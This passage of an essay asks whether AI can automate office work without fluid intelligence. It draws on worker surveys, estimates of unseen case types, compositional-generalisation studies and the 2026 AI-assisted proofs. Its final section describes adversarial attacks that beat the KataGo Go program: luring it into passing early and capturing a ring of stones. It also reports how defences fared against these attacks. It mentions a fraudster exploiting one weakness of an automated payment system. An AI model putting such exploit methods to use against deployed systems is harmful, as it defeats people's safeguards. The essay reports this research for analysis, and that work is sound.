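*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models more broadly. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 roles. In one sequence, an engineer works out which published bug fixes affect a company's older processor, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The later assignments draw on the earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of sequences.

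Those scores reflect more than learning. An agent must meet every criterion to pass an assignment, and failing the first one counts as failing all five, so much of the shortfall may come from ordinary mistakes. Feedback and one more attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt can help even an agent that remembers nothing from earlier work.

Stored lessons can also do harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 12 rounds of program repairs in which certain kinds of task recurred. An agent that applied its lessons everywhere did slightly worse on average than one whose memory never changed. When the agent tested each lesson and used it only on the kind of task it came from, its average performance was 0.055 higher than with an unchanging memory and 0.063 higher than with lessons applied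 everywhere.

### Remembering a firm and solving a new problem

Much of what Patel's editors know is of a familiar kind, such as which tangents he likes to keep and what his audience enjoys. A model with a good enough memory could use these facts as it would any other instruction, without fluid intelligence. Conversely, a person with severe amnesia may reason well through an unfamiliar puzzle and still be unable to hold most jobs.

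Learning on the job takes both memory and fluid intelligence when nobody states what the model should learn. If Patel tells a model to cut every digression about funding, it only has to remember the instruction. If he cuts three digressions without comment, the model must work out what they had in common, and doing so from three examples requires some of the learning efficiency that Chollet calls intelligence. Greenblatt made the related point that people usually count the speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence.

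The large differences Asawa and colleagues found between tasks roughly fit this distinction. Their top system clearly improved when it had to build up a map of radio channels, many of them silent for long periods. It barely improved in a series of disease studies, where it had to infer a hidden structure despite misleading correlations. However, it did learn to forecast sales, which also requires inference. Improvement alone does not show which ability produced it. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) warns that an agent improving on a familiar task may only be recovering knowledge from pretraining rather than learning a new rule.

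Patel's argument therefore suggests that machines need durable memory and efficient learning to take over most office work, which is a different requirement from fluid intelligence. Whether they must also solve new kinds of problems depends on how often those problems arise.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

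Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could solve almost none of the problems in a high-school competition, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved the prize problem without doing either. He argued that AI research should be easier still, because laboratories mainly want to know whether a method works and can test it by experiment. He also cited the evaluation organization METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

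In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reversed the doubts about automated researchers that he had expressed in December 2025. He now expected narrow skill at AI research to come first and produce the general learner, much as Forethought does. He did not withdraw his claim about jobs. He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor", and he still thought it wrong to expect such a system to automate all white-collar work.

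Cindy Wu objected on the social network X that most of the work is defining a measure of progress that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. An automated researcher could improve a model's scores on these measures without an employer's help. Finding out whether a model becomes a better editor after six months with one employer takes much longer, and the researcher could not repeat the six months thousands of times to see which change had helped.

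## How often workers face unfamiliar problems

Chollet thinks every hour of life contains some novelty. The case for trained skill assumes that little of this novelty matters in most jobs. Public agencies have surveyed workers on related questions for decades, but mainly to study job quality and skills, so the results need careful interpretation.

### What workers report

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, has run the European Working Conditions Survey since 1990. For the 2024 wave, Eurofound (2025) interviewed a random sample of 36,644 workers in 35 countries, more than 27,000 of them in the EU. The survey's standard questions cover whether a person's main job involves monotonous tasks, complex tasks, learning new things and solving unforeseen problems.

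In the 2010 and 2015 survey waves, roughly four in five EU workers said their job involved unforeseen problems, and about six in ten said it involved complex tasks. In 2024, 76% said they learned new things at work, and 48% reported monotonous tasks, up from 40% in 1995. If four in five workers still face unforeseen problems, at least 28% must have both unforeseen problems and monotonous tasks.

The 2024 results differ widely by occupation. The second column counts people who can apply their own ideas at least sometimes.

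| Occupation (EU, 2024) | Learn new things | Apply own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 84% | 94% |
| Professionals | 92% | 89% |
| Technicians | 88% | 81% |
| Clerical workers | 79% | 71% |
| Services and sales workers | 65% | 72% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 64% | 87% |
| Craft workers | 75% | 74% |
| Plant and machine operators | 58% | 56% |
| Elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers | 40% | 58% |
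| All | 76% | 77% |

The gap between occupations is 49 percentage points for complex tasks and 62 points for difficult decisions, according to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*.

Clerical workers are slightly more likely than average to learn new things at work, although economists have long regarded much clerical work as routine. Some of what they learn is probably new software. In Eurofound's *EWCS 2024* (2025), 40% of workers said technology had added tasks to their job, and 30% said it had removed some.

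The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a stricter threshold in its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries. Workers reported how often they faced "complex problems that take at least 30 minutes to find a good solution", on a five-point scale from never to every day. The 30 minutes includes only the time needed to think of a solution. According to the OECD's *Which skills are used where*, workers on average faced such problems less than once a week, and 13% faced them daily.

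The European figure of four in five and the OECD's 13% are compatible. Eurofound asks whether a job involves unforeseen problems, so a worker who deals with one a year can truthfully say yes. The OECD's figure counts only people who need at least half an hour of hard thought every day. Half an hour is about 6% of an eight-hour day, but the question sets no maximum, so the true share of their time could be much larger.

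The OECD's measure also depends on working hours. Part-time workers scored 0.41 points lower on the five-point scale than otherwise similar full-time workers. Their work may be easier, but they also have fewer hours in which to meet a hard problem.

### Ratings of problem solving and originality

American researchers more often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which draws on surveys of workers and experts. *Job tasks in the EU* (Sostero, 2025) describes it as covering 41 general work activities in every occupation and nearly 20,000 tasks specific to particular ones. Two of its ratings come closest to measuring novelty. "Complex problem solving" covers identifying a complex problem, weighing the options and carrying out a solution. "Originality" is the ability to produce unusual or clever ideas or to solve problems creatively.

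Each rating has an importance, from 1 to 5, and a level, from 0 to 7. Examples mark points on the level scale. For originality, they have included using a credit card to open a locked door, near the bottom, and inventing a new synthetic fibre, near the top. The level describes how much originality an occupation demands, so a high level does not mean that workers need it often. A chemist may have one inventive idea a year and otherwise run standard tests.

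In *The Future of Employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used originality as one of nine O*NET variables that mark work as hard to computerize. They estimated the probability of computerization for 702 occupations and put 47% of American employment at high risk. Sostero notes that Arntz and colleagues criticized some studies of this kind for ignoring differences in tasks within an occupation. That criticism is especially relevant to novelty, because an occupational average gives the same score to a lawyer who drafts standard leases all year and one who argues points that no court has decided.

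The ratings also describe what a job requires of people, but a machine may match their performance by a different method, as Deep Blue did. O*NET can show in which occupations people use originality, but not how much of their work lies outside a model's training.

### Why the answers mislead in both directions

Workers asked how often they face unfamiliar problems judge by their own experience, so they count problems that are new to them but not to their occupation, such as a young doctor's first case of scurvy. If 100,000 payroll clerks each met one problem a month that was new to them, they would meet 1.2 million unfamiliar problems a year. All of these might belong to a few thousand types that are well known in the occupation.

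Whether a problem was unforeseen is also a weak test of whether it is new. Sostero lists the European question about unforeseen problems as a proxy for creativity. But a late delivery is unforeseen, and a warehouse supervisor may respond by rearranging the afternoon exactly as they did last time. A problem that takes a long time to solve can also be familiar. A school timetable can take days of thought every summer and still be the same kind of puzzle.

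Other work contains more adaptation than people report. A hospital cleaner who works around a visitor's bag, an unfamiliar machine and a patient asleep in a chair would probably not call any of these a problem. Some jobs seem to leave room for improvisation even when workers feel they have little left to learn. Only 40% of workers in elementary occupations say they learn new things, but 58% say they can apply their own ideas at least sometimes. For skilled agricultural workers, the figures are 64% and 87%.

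The OECD's half-hour threshold excludes nearly all such adaptation. In education, problem solving ranks 11th of the 12 skills the OECD compares by frequency of use, after adjusting for workers' and employers' characteristics. But a teacher who notices that a student looks puzzled and finds another way to explain fractions has solved a problem in ten seconds, and may do so thirty times a day. The threshold also excludes problems that experienced workers solve quickly. A mechanic who finds a fault in five minutes would not count it, while an apprentice who needed an hour to find the same fault would.

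These errors do not cancel out predictably. A language model has probably been trained on thousands of explanations of fractions, so the teacher's small adaptations may cause it little trouble. A cleaning robot has much less training data for cases like the bag and the sleeping patient. To estimate training coverage, we need to compare the cases that arise at work with those already on record.

### Customer support and moderately rare problems

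In customer support, each conversation is a separate case with a written record. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The assistant was trained on past conversations, particularly those of successful agents. It suggested replies during a chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

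With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Much of what new agents found unfamiliar was thus already in the company's records.

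The benefit also depended on how common the customer's problem was, and was largest for moderately rare problems. An individual agent seldom met these, but the company as a whole met them often enough for the assistant to learn how to handle them. Suggestions added less for the most common problems, because agents already knew how to deal with them. For the rarest, the assistant had too few past conversations to learn from.

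This middle group exists because a problem can be rare for one worker but common across a large workforce. If a problem comes up in one of every 2,000 chats, an agent who handles ten chats a day will see it about once every 200 working days, or roughly once a year, and may have forgotten the solution by the next time. In a company with 5,000 such agents, the problem comes up 25 times a day.

The assistant was built on GPT-3, so the study is weak evidence of how well current models would handle the rarest problems. The study also measured how much the assistant helped people, not what it could have done alone. Its more lasting result is that pooling many workers' records leaves fewer cases unfamiliar to a model, though it doesn't show what share remains unfamiliar.

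### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

A method from wartime codebreaking can estimate it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes. An employer sorts past cases into types and counts how many types appear exactly once. The chance that the next case belongs to a type not yet on record is then about

N<sub>1</sub> ÷ N,

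where N<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once and N is the total number of cases.

The share of recorded cases whose type appears only once estimates how often the next case will be of a type not yet seen. This works because we can treat each recorded case as if it were the next one. If we remove a case from the record and its type appears nowhere else, that case would have been new to someone who knew only the others. When we repeat this for every case, the ones that would have been new are exactly those whose type appears once.

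Suppose an accounting-support team has a record of 10,000 cases, and 200 of them are of types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next case is of an unseen type is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. At that rate, someone who handles 40 cases a day would meet an average of four such cases in a five-day week. If another 100 types occurred twice, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. Statisticians call the other 98%, the estimated chance that the next case is of a type already seen, the "coverage" of the sample. It corresponds closely to a model's training coverage if the model has trained only on this record.

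One earlier example may not be enough for a model that learns inefficiently, however. The same reasoning gives the chance that the next case belongs to a type with fewer than five earlier examples: it is roughly the share of recorded cases whose type occurs five times or fewer. Say the record also has 60 types that occurred three times, 45 that occurred four times and 36 that occurred five times. The total is

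200 × 1 + 100 × 2 + 60 × 3 + 45 × 4 + 36 × 5 = 940 cases, or 9.4%.

A system that can learn from a single example would be unprepared for 2% of cases, and one that needs five examples would be unprepared for 9.4%, or nearly four a day. The same cases therefore include more unfamiliar work for a less sample-efficient system.

The estimate also depends on how finely the employer sorts the cases. Almost nothing will be new if all questions about invoices count as one type, but everything will be if each customer's exact situation counts as its own type. For automation, two cases should count as the same type if a response that works for one would work for the other with only routine changes. Whether a new combination of familiar problems needs its own type is a separate dispute. Staff can also distort the count by filing all unusual cases under "other", which combines many rare types into one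 common type and makes the work look more familiar than it is.

### Pooling, long tails and change

A model developer can often train on more than one employer's cases. Suppose 50 firms each have a team like the accounting-support team, with 10,000 cases that include 200 types of case that occurred only once. At each firm, 40 of those types arise from the firm's own habits, such as a discount that only one sales manager grants, and the other 160 could occur at any firm.

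The firms' combined record has 500,000 cases. Most of the general types that occurred only once at one firm also occur at another, and perhaps only 500 still occur once in the whole record. The 2,000 firm-specific types don't occur at other firms, so all still occur only once. The estimated chance that the next case is of an unseen type falls to 2,500 ÷ 500,000, or 0.5%. At 40 cases a day, that is one such case a week instead of four.

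Adding another 50 firms would reduce the general part further but leave the firm-specific part at 0.4%, because each new firm adds its own habits as well as its cases. Reducing the firm-specific part requires a longer record from each firm, or a model that learns a firm's habits after deployment.

Even the general part may shrink slowly. In many collections, such as the words in a book, a few types are very common and a long tail of others are rare. In one common mathematical form, the frequency of the type in rank k is proportional to 1/k<sup>a</sup>. A smaller a means a longer tail. When a is greater than 1, the chance of an unseen type falls roughly in proportion to N<sup>−(1 − 1/a)</sup> as the record grows. Starting from 2% at 10,000 cases, two values of a give these results:

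| Cases on record | Shorter tail (a = 2) | Longer tail (a = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 0.32% |

To halve the chance that the next case is of an unseen type, the developer needs four times as many cases in the occupation with the shorter tail and 32 times as many in the one with the longer tail. The chance never reaches zero in either. After the developer had collected 100 million cases in the occupation with the longer tail, a worker handling 40 cases a day would still meet an unseen type about once every eight working days.

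All of this assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as earlier ones, the "static distribution" that Chollet said memorization could handle. If the mix changes, an estimate based on old records will be too low. An employer can check this by listing the types of case that occurred from January to June and calculating what share of July's cases match none of them. If the formula predicted 2% and the July share is 5%, a change in the mix probably accounts for much of the difference.

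Changes in the work can easily matter more than rare types of case. Suppose the government introduces a tax form that causes 3% of all cases from its first day. Within a week, the support team will know the form well. But those cases could remain unfamiliar for a month to a model that learns only through monthly retraining, unless someone adds the new rules to its instructions. For that month, the form would cause more unfamiliar work than all the rare types in the team's original record.

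These calculations show that individual workers can constantly face problems that are new to them, even when few of those problems would be new to a model with access to everyone's cases. The calculations work best for jobs made up of separate, recorded cases, such as insurance claims, support tickets and repairs. Much of a manager's work isn't recorded this way and doesn't fall into obvious categories. For that kind of work, the surveys may be the best evidence available, despite their faults.

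### Why rare cases can matter more than their number

Unfamiliar cases can be an important part of a job even when they are rare. Suppose that mishandling a familiar case costs an employer $20 on average and mishandling an unfamiliar one costs $1,000. If 2% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, the employer has $196,000 at stake in the 9,800 familiar cases and $200,000 in the other 200. A system that handled every familiar case perfectly would cover 98% of the cases but just under half of the money at stake.

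Some occupations are much more lopsided than this. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 less than 3,000 feet above New York. The airline had designed its dual-engine failure checklist for use above 20,000 feet, and the crew did not have time to finish it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, who had flown for nearly 20,000 hours, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Such a flight would make up almost none of a count of his flights by type, but airlines employ experienced pilots partly for their ability to deal with such emergencies.

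The worker surveys cannot measure this difference. The OECD asked about frequency because people find it easier to recall and report objectively than complexity, but it acknowledges that frequency alone may not fully reflect how critical a task is. O*NET rates how important an ability is to a whole occupation, not to particular cases.

An employer with good records can adapt the codebreakers' method to estimate what share of the money at stake will fall in unseen types of case. The employer adds up the money at stake in the cases whose type occurred only once, rather than counting those cases, and divides the total by the money at stake in all cases. In the example above, if the 200 types that occurred once had the assumed costs, the estimated share would be just over half.

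This estimate is least reliable when a single case can involve a very large loss. If one of the 200 cases was a $3 million fraud, that case alone would raise the estimate from about half to more than 90%. Another sample of 10,000 cases might contain no such fraud, or two. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how often new problems will occur, but it may be far too small to show how bad the worst one could be.

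Many rare cases are harmless. For example, a customer's one-letter surname may break a form that nobody has seen fail before, but the repair takes a minute. Other rare cases are important to handle well but can wait for a person, so an employer may still save most of the wages by automating the rest of the work. Jobs are hardest to automate by training alone when an unfamiliar case can be both serious and urgent. Sullenberger had about three and a half minutes between the bird strike and landing in the Hudson.

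## Whether new problems at work are recombinations of familiar ones

If an accounting-support team sorted its cases finely enough, almost every one would be new. For example, a customer might pay twice, in a foreign currency, for a subscription that a merger has just moved to another company. The team may have no matching case on record, but it has often dealt with double payments, currency conversion and transferred subscriptions. The order of work is also standard. The team finds out which company owes the refund, converts the amount, then pays it.

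Patel suggested to Chollet that even original ideas may be combinations of existing ones. A more precise version of the claim is that a task can be new as a whole even when every component, and every way of joining the components, is familiar. For example, when two ledgers disagree after a merger, each entry may be ordinary bookkeeping, but the accountant does not know which ordinary errors combined to produce the difference.

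### How few skills yield many tasks

Imagine an occupation with 100 basic skills in which each task uses five. The number of possible combinations is

100! ÷ (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520.

At the prices Barber and Denain heard, $50 million buys about 10,700 training tasks, or one for every 7,000 combinations. A model that needed to practise each combination would nearly always be unprepared.

However, 100 skills form only 4,950 pairs, and each five-skill task contains ten of them. If the tasks used all skills evenly, 10,700 tasks would include each pair about 22 times and would include about half of the 161,700 possible groups of three at least once. A model that learned each skill, and how to move from any skill to any other, could in principle handle all 75 million combinations. Real jobs use some skills much more than others, so many of the rarer pairs would be missing from the 10,700 tasks.

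### Evidence from patents and scientific papers

If even inventions mostly recombine known parts, new problems in payroll or customer support probably do too. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models the production of ideas on plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. New ideas can then be combined with others, so possible ideas soon become abundant. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form than by the ability to generate them.

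*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Most patents (77%) had at least two codes. About 60% of all patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% reused an existing combination. These shares held steady for almost two centuries, while new codes became much rarer after about 1870.

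Recent inventions may look more familiar than they are partly because of how patents are classified. When the patent office creates a code, it reclassifies older patents that used the same technology, so inventions from the 2000s may still receive codes that did not exist in 2010. Reclassification cannot explain a slowdown that began in the 19th century. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, suggests that recombination might also crowd out fundamentally new ideas.

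The patent data support the first half of the claim, that the components are familiar, much better than the second half. A laser needs highly reflective cavities, a pure medium that intensifies light, and light of specific wavelengths, but a list of these components does not explain how to build one. Inventors reused combinations far more often than a random search would, and in recent decades about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one broad class. Something was guiding inventors towards certain combinations, but we cannot tell what it was from the codes.

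*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee et al., 2013) studied 17.9 million scientific papers. For each pair of references in a paper's bibliography, it compared how often the two journals they came from appeared together in bibliographies with how often they would by chance. It then grouped papers by how common their typical pair was and how common their most unusual pairs were. The table shows the share of 1990s papers in each group that were "hits", meaning among the 5% most cited after eight years.

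| Typical pairs | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to very conventional material. Fewer than 4% of papers had a typical pair that was rarer than chance would predict. But a bibliography is a poor guide to how an author arrived at an idea. Uzzi and colleagues themselves mention that Newton used calculus to develop his laws of gravitation and then presented them using geometry, which was already accepted. His references would have made one of the most original books in science look conventional.

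### Whether models can combine skills

Early neural networks were bad at combining what they had learned. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions. A network that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" could still fail at "jump twice". In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that language models became less accurate as problems required longer chains of calculation. Skill-Mix, from 2024, tested whether models could write a text that used several specified skills. More recent studies investigate which kinds of training teach a model to combine skills.

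In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that already knew several functions for transforming strings of letters. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply one function to the output of another, including in new pairings and in longer chains than it had practised. The ability transferred to a different task whose basic skills the model knew but had never practised combining. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

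This suggests that combining is partly a separate skill, which a model can learn in one setting and use in another. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, likewise found that reinforcement learning handled unseen combinations better than imitation did, because imitation overfitted the combinations common in training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

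Practising the components separately is much less effective than practising them in combination. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a small model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. They trained both on short problems and tested them on longer ones. Practice on sequences also made the model better at single operations, or at least no worse. Practice on single operations barely helped with sequences, especially when the sequences alternated between inserting and deleting.

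The gap was largest when the model had to split a problem into branches and later merge the results. Both copies performed the single operations almost perfectly, but the copy trained only on single operations fell to near-zero accuracy on the longer branching problems. Small errors adding up probably cannot explain this drop, because a model with 98% accuracy per operation would still complete 30 operations in a row 55% of the time.

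He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound on the chance of failing a whole task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations in practice and C measures how poorly that practice covers the situations that arise within a full task. For a task of five steps, C is at least 5. If ε is 1% and practice matches the task perfectly, the model fails at most 5% of the time. If the situations in the task are four times rarer in practice, C is 20 and the model could fail up to 20% of the time. When a situation never arises in practice, as with several branches awaiting attention at once, even a perfect record on single operations guarantees nothing.

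Other experiments suggest that models need to see some combinations before they can form new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not improve a model's performance on chains of algebra problems when the model knew the parts but had seen no worked chains. After the model had seen two-part examples, the same training extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two together. When a problem required a qualitatively new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

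These experiments used controlled problems, and He and colleagues' models had only four to eight billion parameters. Much larger models may combine skills better. Developers can help models combine skills by training them on combined tasks rather than isolated skills. Judging by the count of pairs, this seems feasible, at least in large occupations, because developers need examples of how skills connect, not of every combination.

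Software can do some of the combining too. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and assembles the answers. Each copy may receive a short, familiar request even when the whole task is unlike anything in training.

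Zhang and colleagues trained a model with this harness on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks rose along with its scores on the short ones, whereas the same model without a harness improved mainly on the short ones. The training also carried over to new subjects. For example, practice finding essay questions that called for similar writing helped the model find analogous mathematics problems. But the researchers had chosen pairs of tasks that could be divided in the same way, so the model did not have to invent a new division.

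### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematical research is a hard case for the claim, because AI helped to solve some problems in 2026 that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In September, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster proved that solutions to the Euler equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described the proof as carrying through a promising approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Their method repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The flow amplifies each ripple until that ripple dominates and can carry the next one.

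Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already reached a similar result for related equations with rougher forces, and Buckmaster credits the basic idea to them, not to a language model. The AI's considerable contribution was therefore to extend an existing strategy. By November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had shown that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that they did this with "heavy AI assistance".

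The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, involved a bigger leap. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, locates the difficulty in one estimate for sums over primes. The tools for that estimate come from established branches of number theory and include theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The guide describes the remaining steps as well understood. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the published results that the proof uses.

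Combining these tools took new ideas. Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the problem. That method depends on a kind of multiplicity that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge guided the work towards a setting that resembled a toy problem in which two useful ideas, one of them new, already worked together. Those ideas led Alpöge and Claude to consider chaining theta lifts, each of which would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √X links to study primes up to X, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

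The proof thus fits the claim that new work has familiar components, but not the claim that the ways of combining them are familiar too. Mathematicians may revise this view as they study the proof. The original runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still assumes 13 steps without proving them. The proof is also not evidence that a system without fluid intelligence could do such work, because by then a leading model had matched people on a test of adapting to unfamiliar problems.

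### Choosing what to combine

ARC puzzles pose the same difficulty for the claim on a small scale. Nearly everyone who attempts them already knows the basic concepts involved, but still has to work out which ones apply and how they fit together. If crystallized skill were enough to solve any problem with familiar components, ARC puzzles would not measure fluid intelligence.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes experiments in which models received examples of several simple tasks and of a task that combined them. Contrary to expectation, the examples of the simple tasks did not help the models identify the skills and put them together.

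Producing unusual combinations is not the main obstacle for AI agents. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared agents' solutions to ten past machine-learning contests with between 877 and 3,747 published human solutions per contest. A language model rated the solutions' novelty from 0 to 4. An agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 1.42, while gold-medal human solutions averaged 0.74. Yet only 21% of the agent's runs scored well enough for any medal.

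Irrelevance does not fully explain the agent's novelty, since solutions written for a different contest scored 2.39. Among human solutions, gold-medal ones were more novel on average than silver or bronze ones. In a contest to identify diseases of cassava leaves, the agent found an unusual approach and kept refining it through six attempts that all had the same accuracy. Each run allowed at most ten completed attempts, so a longer search might have done better. But the result fits Weitzman's view that usable ideas are scarcer than new ones.

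At work, people and models often have help finding the right combination of familiar steps. When a customer reports a double payment, for example, the customer describes the problem and the firm's procedures give the order of the steps. Tax forms, building codes and clinical guidelines similarly guide work in other occupations. With this help, trained skill may be enough even if nobody has met that exact combination before.

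Search can also replace insight when a computer can test each attempt quickly. If one test takes a second, 10,000 copies of a model could try all 75 million five-skill combinations in about two hours. If the order of the skills matters too, the search would cover about nine billion possibilities and take ten and a half days. Programming and formal mathematics allow this kind of testing, although their real search spaces are far larger and a model still has to decide where to look. A manager who wants to reorganize a department may get only one attempt a year, so they have to choose a promising combination before trying it. People use fluid intelligence to make that choice when the situation is unfamiliar.

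### How to separate the two views

An experiment could show how much of the difficulty lies in choosing which skills to combine. A developer would train a model on accounting support until it had practised every skill and many combinations of them, then test it on real cases that require combinations it had never seen. If the model performs each skill correctly 99% of the time and combining skills adds no difficulty, it should resolve about 95% of cases that require five skills (0.99<sup>5</sup>).

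A score near 95% would support the view that new problems in this job are familiar ones recombined. If the model scored only 60%, the developer could repeat the test, this time giving the model an ordered list of the skills each case needs. If the score then rose to 95%, the model could already do the work but had failed to choose the right combination of skills. If it stayed at 60%, the model could not connect the skills even with instructions, and the obvious remedy would be more practice on combined tasks.

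To test whether choosing the combination takes fluid intelligence, the developer would need a second model that is also 99% reliable on each skill but much better at unfamiliar puzzles. Equal scores on the unseen combinations would suggest that fluid intelligence adds little in this job. If the second model scored higher, and its lead vanished once both models had the list, its advantage would lie in choosing the combination. The cases would have to come from an employer's records as they arrived, because researchers who design the combinations already know that each one can be solved with the skills they taught.

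## Work where opponents keep changing the problem

The codebreakers' method for estimating how many cases will be unfamiliar assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. That fails when somebody gains from a system's mistakes. Suppose an automated payment system handles 99.99% of a company's invoices correctly but always pays one odd type of invoice, even when it is fake. The error costs almost nothing as long as that type makes up only one invoice in 10,000. But a fraudster who discovers it will send only that type, and the company can then no longer use the system's past record to predict its losses.

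Opponents also have more reason to look for weaknesses in a successful system. Few criminals would study a program that only one small firm uses. But if 10,000 firms use copies of the same model, every copy has the same weaknesses.

Opponents adapt in other kinds of work too. Burglars and hackers look for the entrance that nobody watches. If a lawyer always relies on the same expert witness, opposing lawyers will prepare for that witness. A negotiator who always splits the difference will soon get more extreme opening offers, and an army that always attacks at dawn will find the enemy ready. Chollet's view that people need intelligence to deal with change looks strongest here, because opponents create the change on purpose.

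### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's weights and could only make legal moves.

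Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by luring KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

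The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without finding this weakness.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program on a transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness. The table shows how new or retrained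 attackers did against each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | 4,096 | 96% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Further positions added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

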